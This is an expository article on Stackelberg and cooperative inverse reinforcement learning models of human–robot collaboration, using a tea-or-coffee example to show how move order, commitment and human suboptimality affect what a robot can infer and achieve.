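# Stackelberg Game Models of Human–Robot Collaboration When the Human Is Suboptimal

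## Background: shared goals, hidden information and the order of moves

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first or commits first to a way of playing, and the other player, the follower, sees this and responds. In human–robot collaboration, the model describes a person and a robot who work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The person acts, and the robot observes this and must then choose an action that helps. This is harder because people do not always do what best serves their goals, so the robot has to infer the goal from behaviour that is informative but sometimes mistaken.

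The words "leader" and "follower" refer only to the order of moves. A surgeon who waits to see where a robotic arm settles before she cuts is the follower, even though she is in charge of the operation.

An "assistance game" is any game in which a human and a robot share a reward that depends on something only the human knows. The order of moves is a modelling choice. In the original version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), both players act at the same time in each step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first in each step and the robot responds. The opposite convention is also common. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023) treats the robot as the leader and the human as the follower.

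### One decision-maker

All of these models build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent making decisions over time. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

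A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest optimal Q-value in every state.

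*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example with three cells in a row: left, middle and right. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, a step to the right earns 1 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the agent stays there and can try again one step later. The middle cell's value V therefore satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.976. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the left-hand cell. The Q-value of stepping left from the middle is about 0.79, which is lower than 0.976 but well above zero because the agent can still come back. Q-values therefore measure how bad a mistake is, and models of imperfect humans depend on this.

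### Two players and one reward

A game adds a second decision-maker. In the simplest form, each player picks one action without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists what each player receives for each pair of actions. In a common-reward game, both players receive the same reward, so each cell holds a single number. Garrido-Merchán describes this as the only multi-agent setting in which "optimal" is unambiguous, since no player can gain at the other's expense.

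A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for both players than another outcome, even when they share a reward and have no hidden information. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa out of a house they both know fully. They earn a shared reward of 2 if both head for the front door, 1 if both head for the back door, and 0 if they pull in different directions. Both heading for the front is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both heading for the back, because either person who switched alone would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

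### Commitment and the Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Stackelberg model, the players move in sequence instead of simultaneously. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described it in 1934 for markets in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do. In the textbook two-firm case, the firm that moves first can earn considerably more than it would if both chose at once.

The leader must be unable to go back on the commitment, and the follower must see it before moving, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. He illustrates the effect with the following game, in which the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

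| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and picks Left, so each earns 1. If the row player, as leader, can commit to Down, the column player's best response as follower is Right, and the leader earns 2. Just announcing Down would not work, because the follower knows the leader would gain by switching to Up afterwards.

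The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right remains the follower's best response and her expected payoff is 2.49. Conitzer stresses that this differs from tossing a coin and then committing to the result. In that case, the follower sees the result before he moves, and she cannot get more than 2.

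In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes her best choice given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower plays that response. The definition also needs a rule for ties. At 50–50, the follower in this game is indifferent between Left and Right, while the leader expects 2.5 from one and 0.5 from the other. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one he breaks them against her. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes the strong version as the most widely used. It is usually defended on the grounds that the leader can often secure the response she wants by shifting her commitment slightly, as the 49–51 mixture does here.

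Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, partly accept that defence. They restate a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that, for almost all payoff tables, a leader facing unfavourable tie-breaking can get as close as she likes to what she would earn under favourable tie-breaking. But they also prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution then, with probability one, the leader's best commitment is unique and is either a single action, in which case ties do no harm, or a mixture, in which case the follower has another best response that leaves her worse off. A leader who moves slightly away from the tie is still at risk if the follower is imperfect. Against the 49–51 mixture, a follower who plays Left by mistake lowers his own payoff by only 0.02 and the leader's by 2.

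When the leader and follower share a reward and have full information, it doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties. If the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too, because both receive the same reward. The strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria therefore coincide.

### When both players know the goal

The order of moves also matters much less in that setting. The leader chooses an action that makes the highest payoff in the table available, and the follower then picks that cell, so the team gets that payoff whoever goes first. If both move simultaneously, that cell is still a Nash equilibrium, but there may also be worse equilibria. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (2019) states that in a fully cooperative game the Stackelberg equilibrium always reaches the best outcome, while only the best of the Nash equilibria does. Moving first lets the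 team settle on one equilibrium, as when one person carrying the sofa sets off towards the front door and the other follows.

The same point holds when actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or speeds. Let x be the leader's action, r(x) the follower's best response, and f₁ and f₂ the two players' costs. The slope of the leader's cost is

∂f₁/∂x + (∂f₁/∂y) × r′(x),

where y stands for the follower's action. The second term is the leader's allowance for the follower's reaction, and in Garrido-Merchán's account it is exactly what distinguishes a leader from a player who moves simultaneously. Li and Han observe that in the fully collaborative case, where f₁ = f₂, the follower has already chosen y so that ∂f₁/∂y is zero. The term vanishes, and for small changes the leader has no reason to behave differently from a simultaneous mover.

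The result is similar over many steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that if the robot also knew the goal, the game would reduce to an MDP with one planner choosing both players' actions.

This reasoning assumes that the follower responds well. In *Stackelberg Strategic Guidance for Heterogeneous Robots Collaboration*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) study two robot arms that sort objects together, one of which can plan several steps ahead while the other considers only the current step. The arm with more computing power moves first at each stage, anticipates the other's short-sighted reply, and recommends better moves to it. They suggest giving the leader the same utility as the follower as one way to make the guidance helpful. In their simulations, the pair finished more efficiently than under a greedy baseline and avoided undoing each other's work. Both arms could see the state perfectly,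 and leadership was useful because one of them could not plan ahead.

### When only the human knows the goal

In an assistance game, a goal θ determines the reward function. The human knows θ and the robot does not, but both know how likely each goal was at the start. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human acts first, and the robot observes that action before choosing its own. The team then receives a reward that depends on both actions and on θ, and the state changes. The players look for the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted total reward, averaged over the possible goals.

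The robot represents its knowledge as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. In a simple example from Garrido-Merchán, an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. In an assistance game, the human's actions replace the sensor readings, but their reliability depends on how she chooses them.

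Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual method for this inference. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Bayesian IRL gives a probability for each candidate reward, while other versions give a single estimate. Either way, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the human's actions depend on her goal. A common one is the Boltzmann-rational human, who is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, traditional IRL also assumes that the person acts alone. Someone working beside a robot, however, may choose an action partly for its effect on what the robot does next.

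When θ is hidden from the robot, the order of moves affects what the robot can know when it acts. If the human goes first, the robot can respond to her action and use it as evidence about the goal. If they move at the same time, the robot has to act on its prior beliefs. If the robot goes first, its move reveals nothing about θ, but the human can adapt to it knowing her goal. Because they share a reward and the robot could always ignore her action, seeing it cannot lower the best total reward the team could achieve. However, a robot with a wrong model of the human may misread her action and do worse than if it had ignored it.

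The human's incentives also change. A robot that is unsure of the goal picks the response that is best on average over its belief, which is generally not the best one for the actual goal. The second term in the slope above therefore no longer vanishes for the human, so she has a reason to take the robot's reaction into account. How ties are broken also matters again, since the robot may be indifferent between two responses that differ greatly in value to her. Acting first also differs from committing to a policy, because the robot sees her action but not the rule she used to choose it, and the action's meaning depends on that rule.

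There is some evidence that an informed player's first move affects people in this way. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment in which people contributed to a joint project and the leader had private information about the returns. Leading by example raised both contributions and earnings. But each participant had their own earnings, so followers had a reason to suspect the leader that a robot with a common reward does not have.

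### The tea-or-coffee example

All the models that follow use the same constructed example. A human wants either tea or coffee, each with probability 1/2. She knows which, but the robot knows only the probabilities. She picks up the kettle, tea leaves or coffee beans. The kettle is worth 1 for either drink. Tea leaves are worth 0.8 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee, and coffee beans are worth 0.8 if she wants coffee and 0 if she wants tea. The robot fetches the teapot, fetches the coffee press, or waits. The right vessel adds 1, the wrong one subtracts 2, and waiting adds 0. The team's payoff is the sum of the values from the human's and robot's actions. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff if she wants tea and the second is the payoff if she wants coffee.

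| Human takes | Robot fetches teapot | Robot fetches coffee press | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kettle** | 2 / −1 | −1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| **Tea leaves** | 1.8 / −2 | −1.2 / 1 | 0.8 / 0 |
| **Coffee beans** | 1 / −1.2 | −2 / 1.8 | 0 / 0.8 |

If the robot knew the drink, she would take the kettle, the robot would fetch the right vessel, and the team would earn 2 in whatever order they moved. But the robot does not know the drink, and the kettle, the most useful object for her to pick up, is equally useful for both drinks. She must decide what to take, and the robot must decide what to do when it sees the object in her hand. The best choices may depend on whether the robot moves after her, at the same moment or before her, and on whether she sometimes reaches for the wrong jar.

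## Simultaneous moves: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

If the human and the robot in the tea-or-coffee example act simultaneously, the robot can't see what she picks up before it chooses. Tea and coffee are equally likely, so fetching either vessel adds 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, and the robot does better to wait. Her action can't affect the robot's choice, so she takes the kettle and the team earns 1, half what it would earn if the robot knew the drink.

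The robot can learn more from the human's actions when the game lasts for several steps, because it sees each action before the next step begins. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced CIRL to describe this kind of repeated interaction. In CIRL, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward. If it simply inferred her reward function by IRL and adopted it, a coffee drinker's robot would want coffee itself. The robot also acts alongside the human instead of only watching her, which gives her good reason to show it what she wants.

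### The definition

A CIRL game has the following parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the robot
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the goal
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the goal
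- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a goal θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀ and see the state, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the world moves to its next state.

When the human acts, she therefore knows θ, the current state and both players' earlier actions. The robot knows all of this except θ. Neither knows what the other is doing in the current step. Although the robot "receives" the reward, its policy takes only states and actions as inputs, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards. Turn-taking is a special case in which the game ignores the human's action in one step and the robot's in the next.

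### From two players to one planner

CIRL is a kind of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a class of problems that is very hard to solve in general. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on a belief about the hidden part. In a decentralised POMDP, several agents share a reward but make separate observations, so each may have to consider what the others have seen, what they believe it has seen, and so on. The best general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

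Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL avoids most of this difficulty, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. They imagine a coordinator who plans for both players but does not know θ. In each step:

1. The coordinator looks at the state and at what both players have done so far.
2. It picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human. The rule lists what she should do for each possible goal, such as "take the kettle for tea and the coffee beans for coffee".
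3. The human looks up her own goal in the rule and acts accordingly.
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every goal for which the rule prescribed something else.

The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP, and it can achieve exactly what the two players can. Once the history is fixed, any policy the human might follow is a rule that assigns an action to each goal, so the coordinator can prescribe it. The coordinator can also copy the robot's policy, because it sees everything the robot sees. Conversely, each player can work out the coordinator's plan from public information and carry out their own part. An anonymous reviewer, in the reviews NIPS published for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), thought the original proof was wrong or unclear on this last point, since the coordinator's action includes a rule for the human. The objection does not affect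 the result, because the robot can compute the whole plan and ignore the human's part. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, explains this more clearly.

In any POMDP, the agent can act optimally using only its current belief. The coordinator knows the state of the world, so its belief concerns only θ. The robot has seen the same evidence and, if it knows the human's decision rule, has the same belief. The robot's belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything in the past that matters for acting well. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on the state, the robot's belief and θ. The human needs the robot's belief because the effect of her action depends on what the robot believes,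 and she can calculate it because she has seen everything the robot has.

The coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, whereas a general decentralised POMDP would also need to include each player's history of observations. But the coordinator has many more actions, because each one pairs a decision rule for the human with a robot action, giving |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations. For tea or coffee, with three objects and three robot actions, this is 3² × 3 = 27. With ten possible drinks, it would be 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147.

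### The best joint policy and worse equilibria

Solving the coordinator's problem gives the best joint policy, the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, but there can also be worse equilibria, as with the two people carrying the sofa.

Suppose the human and the robot make the same drink in each of two rounds, with simultaneous moves and no discounting. In one equilibrium, she takes the kettle both times and the robot always waits, for a total payoff of 2. Her action carries no information, so the robot has no reason to respond to it, and without a response she has no reason to take anything else.

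In a better equilibrium, she starts with tea leaves if she wants tea and coffee beans if she wants coffee. The first round yields 0.8, but the robot then knows which drink she wants, so the second round yields 2, for a total of 2.8. She has no reason to switch to the kettle if the robot would keep waiting after seeing it.

The best pair does slightly better. She starts with the kettle if she wants tea and the coffee beans if she wants coffee. The robot can still tell which drink she wants, but only one of these choices reduces her reward in the first round, so the total averages 2.9. Starting with the kettle for coffee and the tea leaves for tea also averages 2.9.

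The payoffs favour neither code. If the human uses the first and the robot expects the second, the robot responds to a request for tea by fetching the coffee press, and the team earns 1 − 1 = 0 over the two rounds. Even if the robot understands the coffee beans correctly, so that the team earns 2.8 when she wants coffee, the average is 1.4, which is less than the team would earn if the robot ignored her.

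Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the best joint policy as the best that the human and robot can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The coordinator formulation builds in this agreement because the coordinator chooses both policies, whereas an engineer can program only the robot's. The paper sets aside the problem of choosing among several optimal policy pairs and leaves to future work how two independent players would reach an equilibrium. One NIPS reviewer wanted more justification for using Nash equilibrium, since a game can have several equilibria with different values.

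Hadfield-Menell later proved that mutual best responses can fall short of the best joint policy. In the example used, the human demonstrates routes on a map without lava, and the robot must then choose between a map with lava and one without. The human may like or dislike lava, but her other goals are the same either way, and several routes meet them equally well. If she picks one of these routes at random, the robot learns nothing about her attitude to lava, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If they have agreed which route means she likes lava and which means she dislikes it, she can tell the robot her preference while still taking an equally good route. Swapping the two meanings would work just as well.

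This agreement also includes the shared prior P₀, a probability distribution over the human's goals. The human knows her own goal, but she needs the prior to predict what the robot will do. If she thinks the robot already expects tea when it expects coffee, she will misjudge what her next action has to convey.

### Apprenticeship and demonstration by expert

Many robots first learn from a person's demonstration and then act on their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a turn-based CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. The robot gets no new evidence about θ during deployment, so it should maximize expected reward under the belief it held at the end of the learning phase. When the reward is linear in θ, this means acting as if θ equaled its mean under that belief.

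Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume "demonstration by expert", meaning that the human maximizes reward during the demonstration and ignores what the robot will infer. Under this assumption, the robot's best response is to run IRL and then act on the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether the human would still want to behave this way given that response.

In the counterexample, a human and a robot make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

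An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips are worth 50 in total, so the robot makes 90 staples.

When θ is 0.49, the human values the two items almost equally. If she acts as an expert demonstrator, she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her best response to the robot is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert demonstrator would do so only at θ = 0.5. This proves that expert demonstration is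 not her best response to a robot that has adapted to it.

The robot's best response to her new rule is the same as before, so the two are in equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the new rule changes her behaviour over just a tenth of the range. In this example, the result depends on the human and the robot having different actions. If she had the robot's three options, an expert would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and the robot could copy her.

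### The 2016 grid experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, in which the human and the robot had the same moves. The reward of each cell in a grid depended on how close it was to several fixed points, and θ gave the weight of each point, positive or negative. The human steered for the first half of the game while the robot watched, and then the robot took over. The robot estimated θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which finds weights under which a person's expected feature totals match those of the demonstration. The feature totals here measure how much time a path spends near each point.

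The authors compared an expert, who maximised reward while steering, with a teacher who approximated the best response to this robot. The teacher first worked out φ(θ), the feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with her weights. She then chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) stands for the path's own totals. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading picture, and η sets its size. In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both good areas.

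Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested each kind of human on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights at each of two difficulty levels, one with three features and one with ten. Their main measure was regret, the difference between what the robot could have earned if it had known θ and what it did earn, so lower numbers are better in the results below.

| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
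|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between inferred and true behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in the estimated rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With ten features, the teacher's robot estimated the rewards almost as badly as the expert's but had about a quarter of the regret. It had learned enough to choose good paths without learning the weights accurately. The paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten features, but the reductions in regret were similar in the two versions, at 11.1 and 11.8. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell considers the three-feature version easier to teach.

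These experiments had no human participants, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn. A reviewer asked whether the expert did badly because she could show only one path. This seems plausible, since demonstrations from several starting points would reveal more of the map, but the experiment didn't test it.

Hadfield-Menell also varied how rational the robot expected the teacher to be, using a parameter β that is 0 for random behaviour and grows as behaviour approaches perfection. Regret was lowest at an intermediate β. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects near-perfect behaviour, many different weights predict the same path, and the teacher cannot show which of them is right.

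### A faster update that allows for mistakes

The coordinator had so many decision rules to consider that CIRL could be solved only for tiny problems, and the solutions were optimal only if the human was perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) addressed both limitations by changing the Bellman update. In this step, a planner calculates the value of acting now from the value of what comes later.

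Their planner works backwards from the end of the game and evaluates plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for each action a the human might take, a follow-up plan v(a). Since the human knows θ, she is never uncertain about the state. Once the plan is fixed, the planner can calculate the value to her of each action:

Q(a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ) × V(s′, v(a))

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s′, v(a)) is the value of continuing with the follow-up plan from s′, and the states include θ. A rational human picks the action with the highest Q, so the value of the plan is

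V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ × max Q(a)

The planner calculates the human's best decision rule directly instead of comparing all the possible ones, so it chooses only among the robot's actions. In the tea-or-coffee example, this leaves 3 options instead of 27, and the number stays at 3 even with ten drinks. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

The calculation resembles a Stackelberg game in which the robot leads. It finds the human's best response to each robot plan, then picks the plan with the best outcome. Because the players share a reward, this plan and a rational human's response to it form the best joint policy. The players still move simultaneously in the game, but the method assumes that the human knows the robot's plan.

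To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the human is to take each action. These probabilities can come from any model in which they depend on her Q-values. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which she takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a)).

In the two-round drinks game, suppose the robot plans to treat the kettle as a sign of tea, and only the human's first choice is noisy, with β = 1. If she wants coffee, the Q-values are 2.8 for the beans, 0 for the kettle and −1 for the tea leaves, so she takes the beans about 92% of the time. If she wants tea, the Q-values are 3 for the kettle and 2.8 for the tea leaves. She takes the kettle 54% of the time and the tea leaves 45%, but the robot correctly infers tea from either one. Her errors depend on the robot's plan, and the planner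 can take this into account when choosing a plan. To do so, the planner must know β or some other description of her errors in advance.

The new method was much faster in a simulated cooking task. In each step, the human and the robot each prepared one unit of an ingredient or did nothing, and they earned a reward of 1 if they completed the recipe the human had in mind. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, exact planning took about 395 seconds with the older method and 0.11 seconds with the new one, a factor of roughly 3,500. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in 0.31 seconds. Both methods scaled less well with the number of ingredients. With three ingredients, the older method did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds. The same change also improved approximate planners, which could then handle a version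 of the task with about 10¹⁰ states.

### Cooking with imperfect humans

Malik and colleagues used the faster method to test what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. They simulated a teaching human, who takes account of what the robot will infer, and a literal human, who acts as if alone. Each could be rational or Boltzmann-rational, and the robot could plan for any of these four types. The next table gives the proportion of games in which the human and robot made the right dish, with three ingredients and four recipes.

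| Actual human | Robot expects: teaching, rational | Teaching, Boltzmann | Literal, rational | Literal, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teaching, rational** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Teaching, Boltzmann** | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| **Literal, rational** | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| **Literal, Boltzmann** | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's assumptions. Noise hardly reduced success when the human was teaching, but reduced it sharply when the human was literal. Correctly expecting noise helped the robot most when the human was both literal and noisy, and even then the pair succeeded less than half the time. A larger simulation, which added other kinds of error and a bias towards doing nothing, showed a similar pattern.

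Malik and colleagues also ran what they called a very preliminary study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person worked with two virtual robots, one that planned with CIRL and one that used IRL. They made one dish with each robot at each of four difficulty levels, which ranged from two to five possible recipes. The person and robot had two steps to finish each dish. In each step, the robot moved first and the person saw its choice before making their own, so the study did not test simultaneous moves. The person could adapt to the robot within a step, but the robot could learn from the person only between steps.

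Across all levels, people did somewhat better with the CIRL robot, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). There was no clear difference with fewer than five recipes. With five, the difference was significant, but each person made only one attempt with each robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot and nine found it easier to work with, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not, and this may have influenced their ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients that would eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

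## The human moves first and the robot responds

In CIRL, the robot learns from the human's earlier actions but cannot see the one she is taking now. If she acts first in each step, the robot can see her current action before choosing its own. In one round of the tea-or-coffee example, this raises the team's maximum reward from 1 to 1.9.

### Acting first and committing first

"The human leads" can mean two things. She may act first in each round, so the robot sees her action before choosing its own. Or she may commit to a policy that specifies what she will do for each goal, and the robot knows this policy before play begins.

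To interpret the human's action, the robot needs to know her policy, the rule by which she chooses actions based on what she wants. Suppose the robot sees her pick up the kettle. If she does this only when she wants tea, the robot can be sure she wants tea. If she does it only when she wants coffee, the robot can be sure she wants coffee. If she always does it, the robot learns nothing about which she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence on her whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

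The human can lead by acting first or by having a policy the robot knows, and either can occur without the other. A robot that helps a stranger sees her act first but does not know her policy. In a simultaneous game, the robot may know her policy perfectly without seeing her current action.

A person in a kitchen rarely makes the binding, visible commitment that a Stackelberg model requires, so the robot has to rely on a human model chosen by its designers or on what it has seen her do before. In general games, the leader's payoff can suffer when the follower has to learn her commitment by observation. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies leaders with two actions whose followers have seen only a finite number of their past moves. However many moves the follower has seen, a leader who plays her ideal Stackelberg commitment gets less than the ideal payoff if that commitment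 is to randomize between her two actions and her payoff drops suddenly at the point where the follower changes his response.

With a common reward, this drop does not occur, because the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is. She also doesn't need to randomize, because against any fixed robot policy, a mixture earns a weighted average of what the deterministic policies in it earn, so at least one of them earns at least as much.

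### The leader's problem

Let J(π_H, π_R) be the expected total reward when the human follows policy π_H and the robot follows π_R, averaged over the possible goals. Let BR(π_H) be the robot's best response to π_H. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) defines BR in this way, as a function that takes a human policy and returns a robot policy. A human who commits first has to solve

max over π_H of J(π_H, BR(π_H))

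The robot's reward is also J, so a best response is a policy that makes J as large as possible while π_H stays fixed:

J(π_H, BR(π_H)) = max over π_R of J(π_H, π_R)

Maximising both sides over π_H gives

max over π_H of J(π_H, BR(π_H)) = max over π_H and π_R of J(π_H, π_R)

The right-hand side is the value of the best joint policy, so a human who commits first, with a robot that best-responds, earns what a coordinator could earn by choosing both policies. The same holds if the robot commits first, because the two maximisations on the right can go in either order. As Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the best equilibrium in a game with common interests is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

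The proof holds the order of actions fixed and changes only who commits first. It shows that with a common reward, the order of commitment does not affect the best achievable value. The order of actions can affect it, because when the human acts first, the robot has more policies to choose from than in simultaneous play, and the best joint policy may have a higher value.

Finding BR(π_H) can be hard in long games. Once the human's policy is fixed, she is effectively part of the robot's environment, and the robot faces a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (2025) first used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to try to solve such a problem in a large building game. The robot did not help a simulated human at all, and the researchers switched to a method that plans by searching through possible moves.

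The proof also depends on the common reward, which some engineering models with a human leader lack. *Signal Prediction for Loss Mitigation in Tactile Internet* (Vahedifar and Zhang, 2025) models a person who operates a distant robot by touch over a network that sometimes loses data. The human is the leader and the robot the follower, and neither has a hidden goal to infer. A neural network on each side predicts the other side's next position, velocity and force. The human's side maximises the mutual information between the robot's predicted and actual signals, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The robot's side instead minimises the divergence between the human's predicted and actual signals.

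On recorded data, the network on the human's side predicted the robot's signals with 81% to 95% accuracy, and the one on the robot's side predicted the human's signals with 70% to 90%. Vahedifar and Zhang attribute the gap to the human's role as leader, but the human-side network was also larger, with 12 layers instead of 8, and predicted a different signal. Each prediction took 6 to 22 milliseconds, while the most demanding applications allow about one.

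"Leader–follower" can also describe who gives way. In *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025), a parameter sets how a human and a robot divide the effort of avoiding a collision. At 0.05, the human goes straight to her destination and the robot takes a long detour. At 0.5, they share the effort more equally. The paper calls the first case essentially a leader–follower scenario, although the parameter doesn't set the order of moves.

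### One round of tea or coffee

The team earns 1 when both players act simultaneously, and it can't earn more if the robot acts first. If the robot fetches the teapot, the human's best reply is the kettle, whichever drink she wants. The team then earns 2 if she wants tea and −1 if she wants coffee, an average of 0.5. Fetching the coffee press also earns an average of 0.5, so the robot waits and the team earns 1.

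If the human acts first, the robot can respond differently to each object she takes. She has nine deterministic policies, since she can take any of three objects for each of two drinks. The next table shows the team's average payoff for each policy when the robot knows it and best-responds.

| | Kettle for coffee | Tea leaves for coffee | Coffee beans for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kettle for tea** | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
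| **Tea leaves for tea** | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| **Coffee beans for tea** | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If she always takes the kettle, the robot still assigns equal probability to tea and coffee, so it waits and the team earns 1. If she takes the leaves for tea and the beans for coffee, the robot fetches the right vessel and the team earns 1.8 either way. She can do slightly better by taking the kettle for tea and the beans for coffee, which earns 2 for tea and 1.8 for coffee.

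The team cannot earn the 2 it would get if the robot knew the drink. To tell the robot which drink she wants, the human must take something other than the kettle for at least one of the drinks, which lowers the team's reward by 0.2 half the time. Taking beans for tea and leaves for coffee also identifies the drink perfectly, but the team then earns only 1 because she always picks up something useless.

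### Two equally good codes

Using the leaves to signal tea and the kettle to signal coffee also earns 1.9, so the players face the same choice between mirror-image codes as in the two-round game. The robot can interpret the human's action if she has committed to one code and it knows which. If it only sees her act first, it may not know whether the kettle means tea or coffee.

If the robot expects the wrong code, the average falls to 0.4. It fetches the wrong vessel when it sees the kettle, which earns −1, but it can reasonably infer the matching drink from an unexpected jar of leaves or beans, which earns 1.8.

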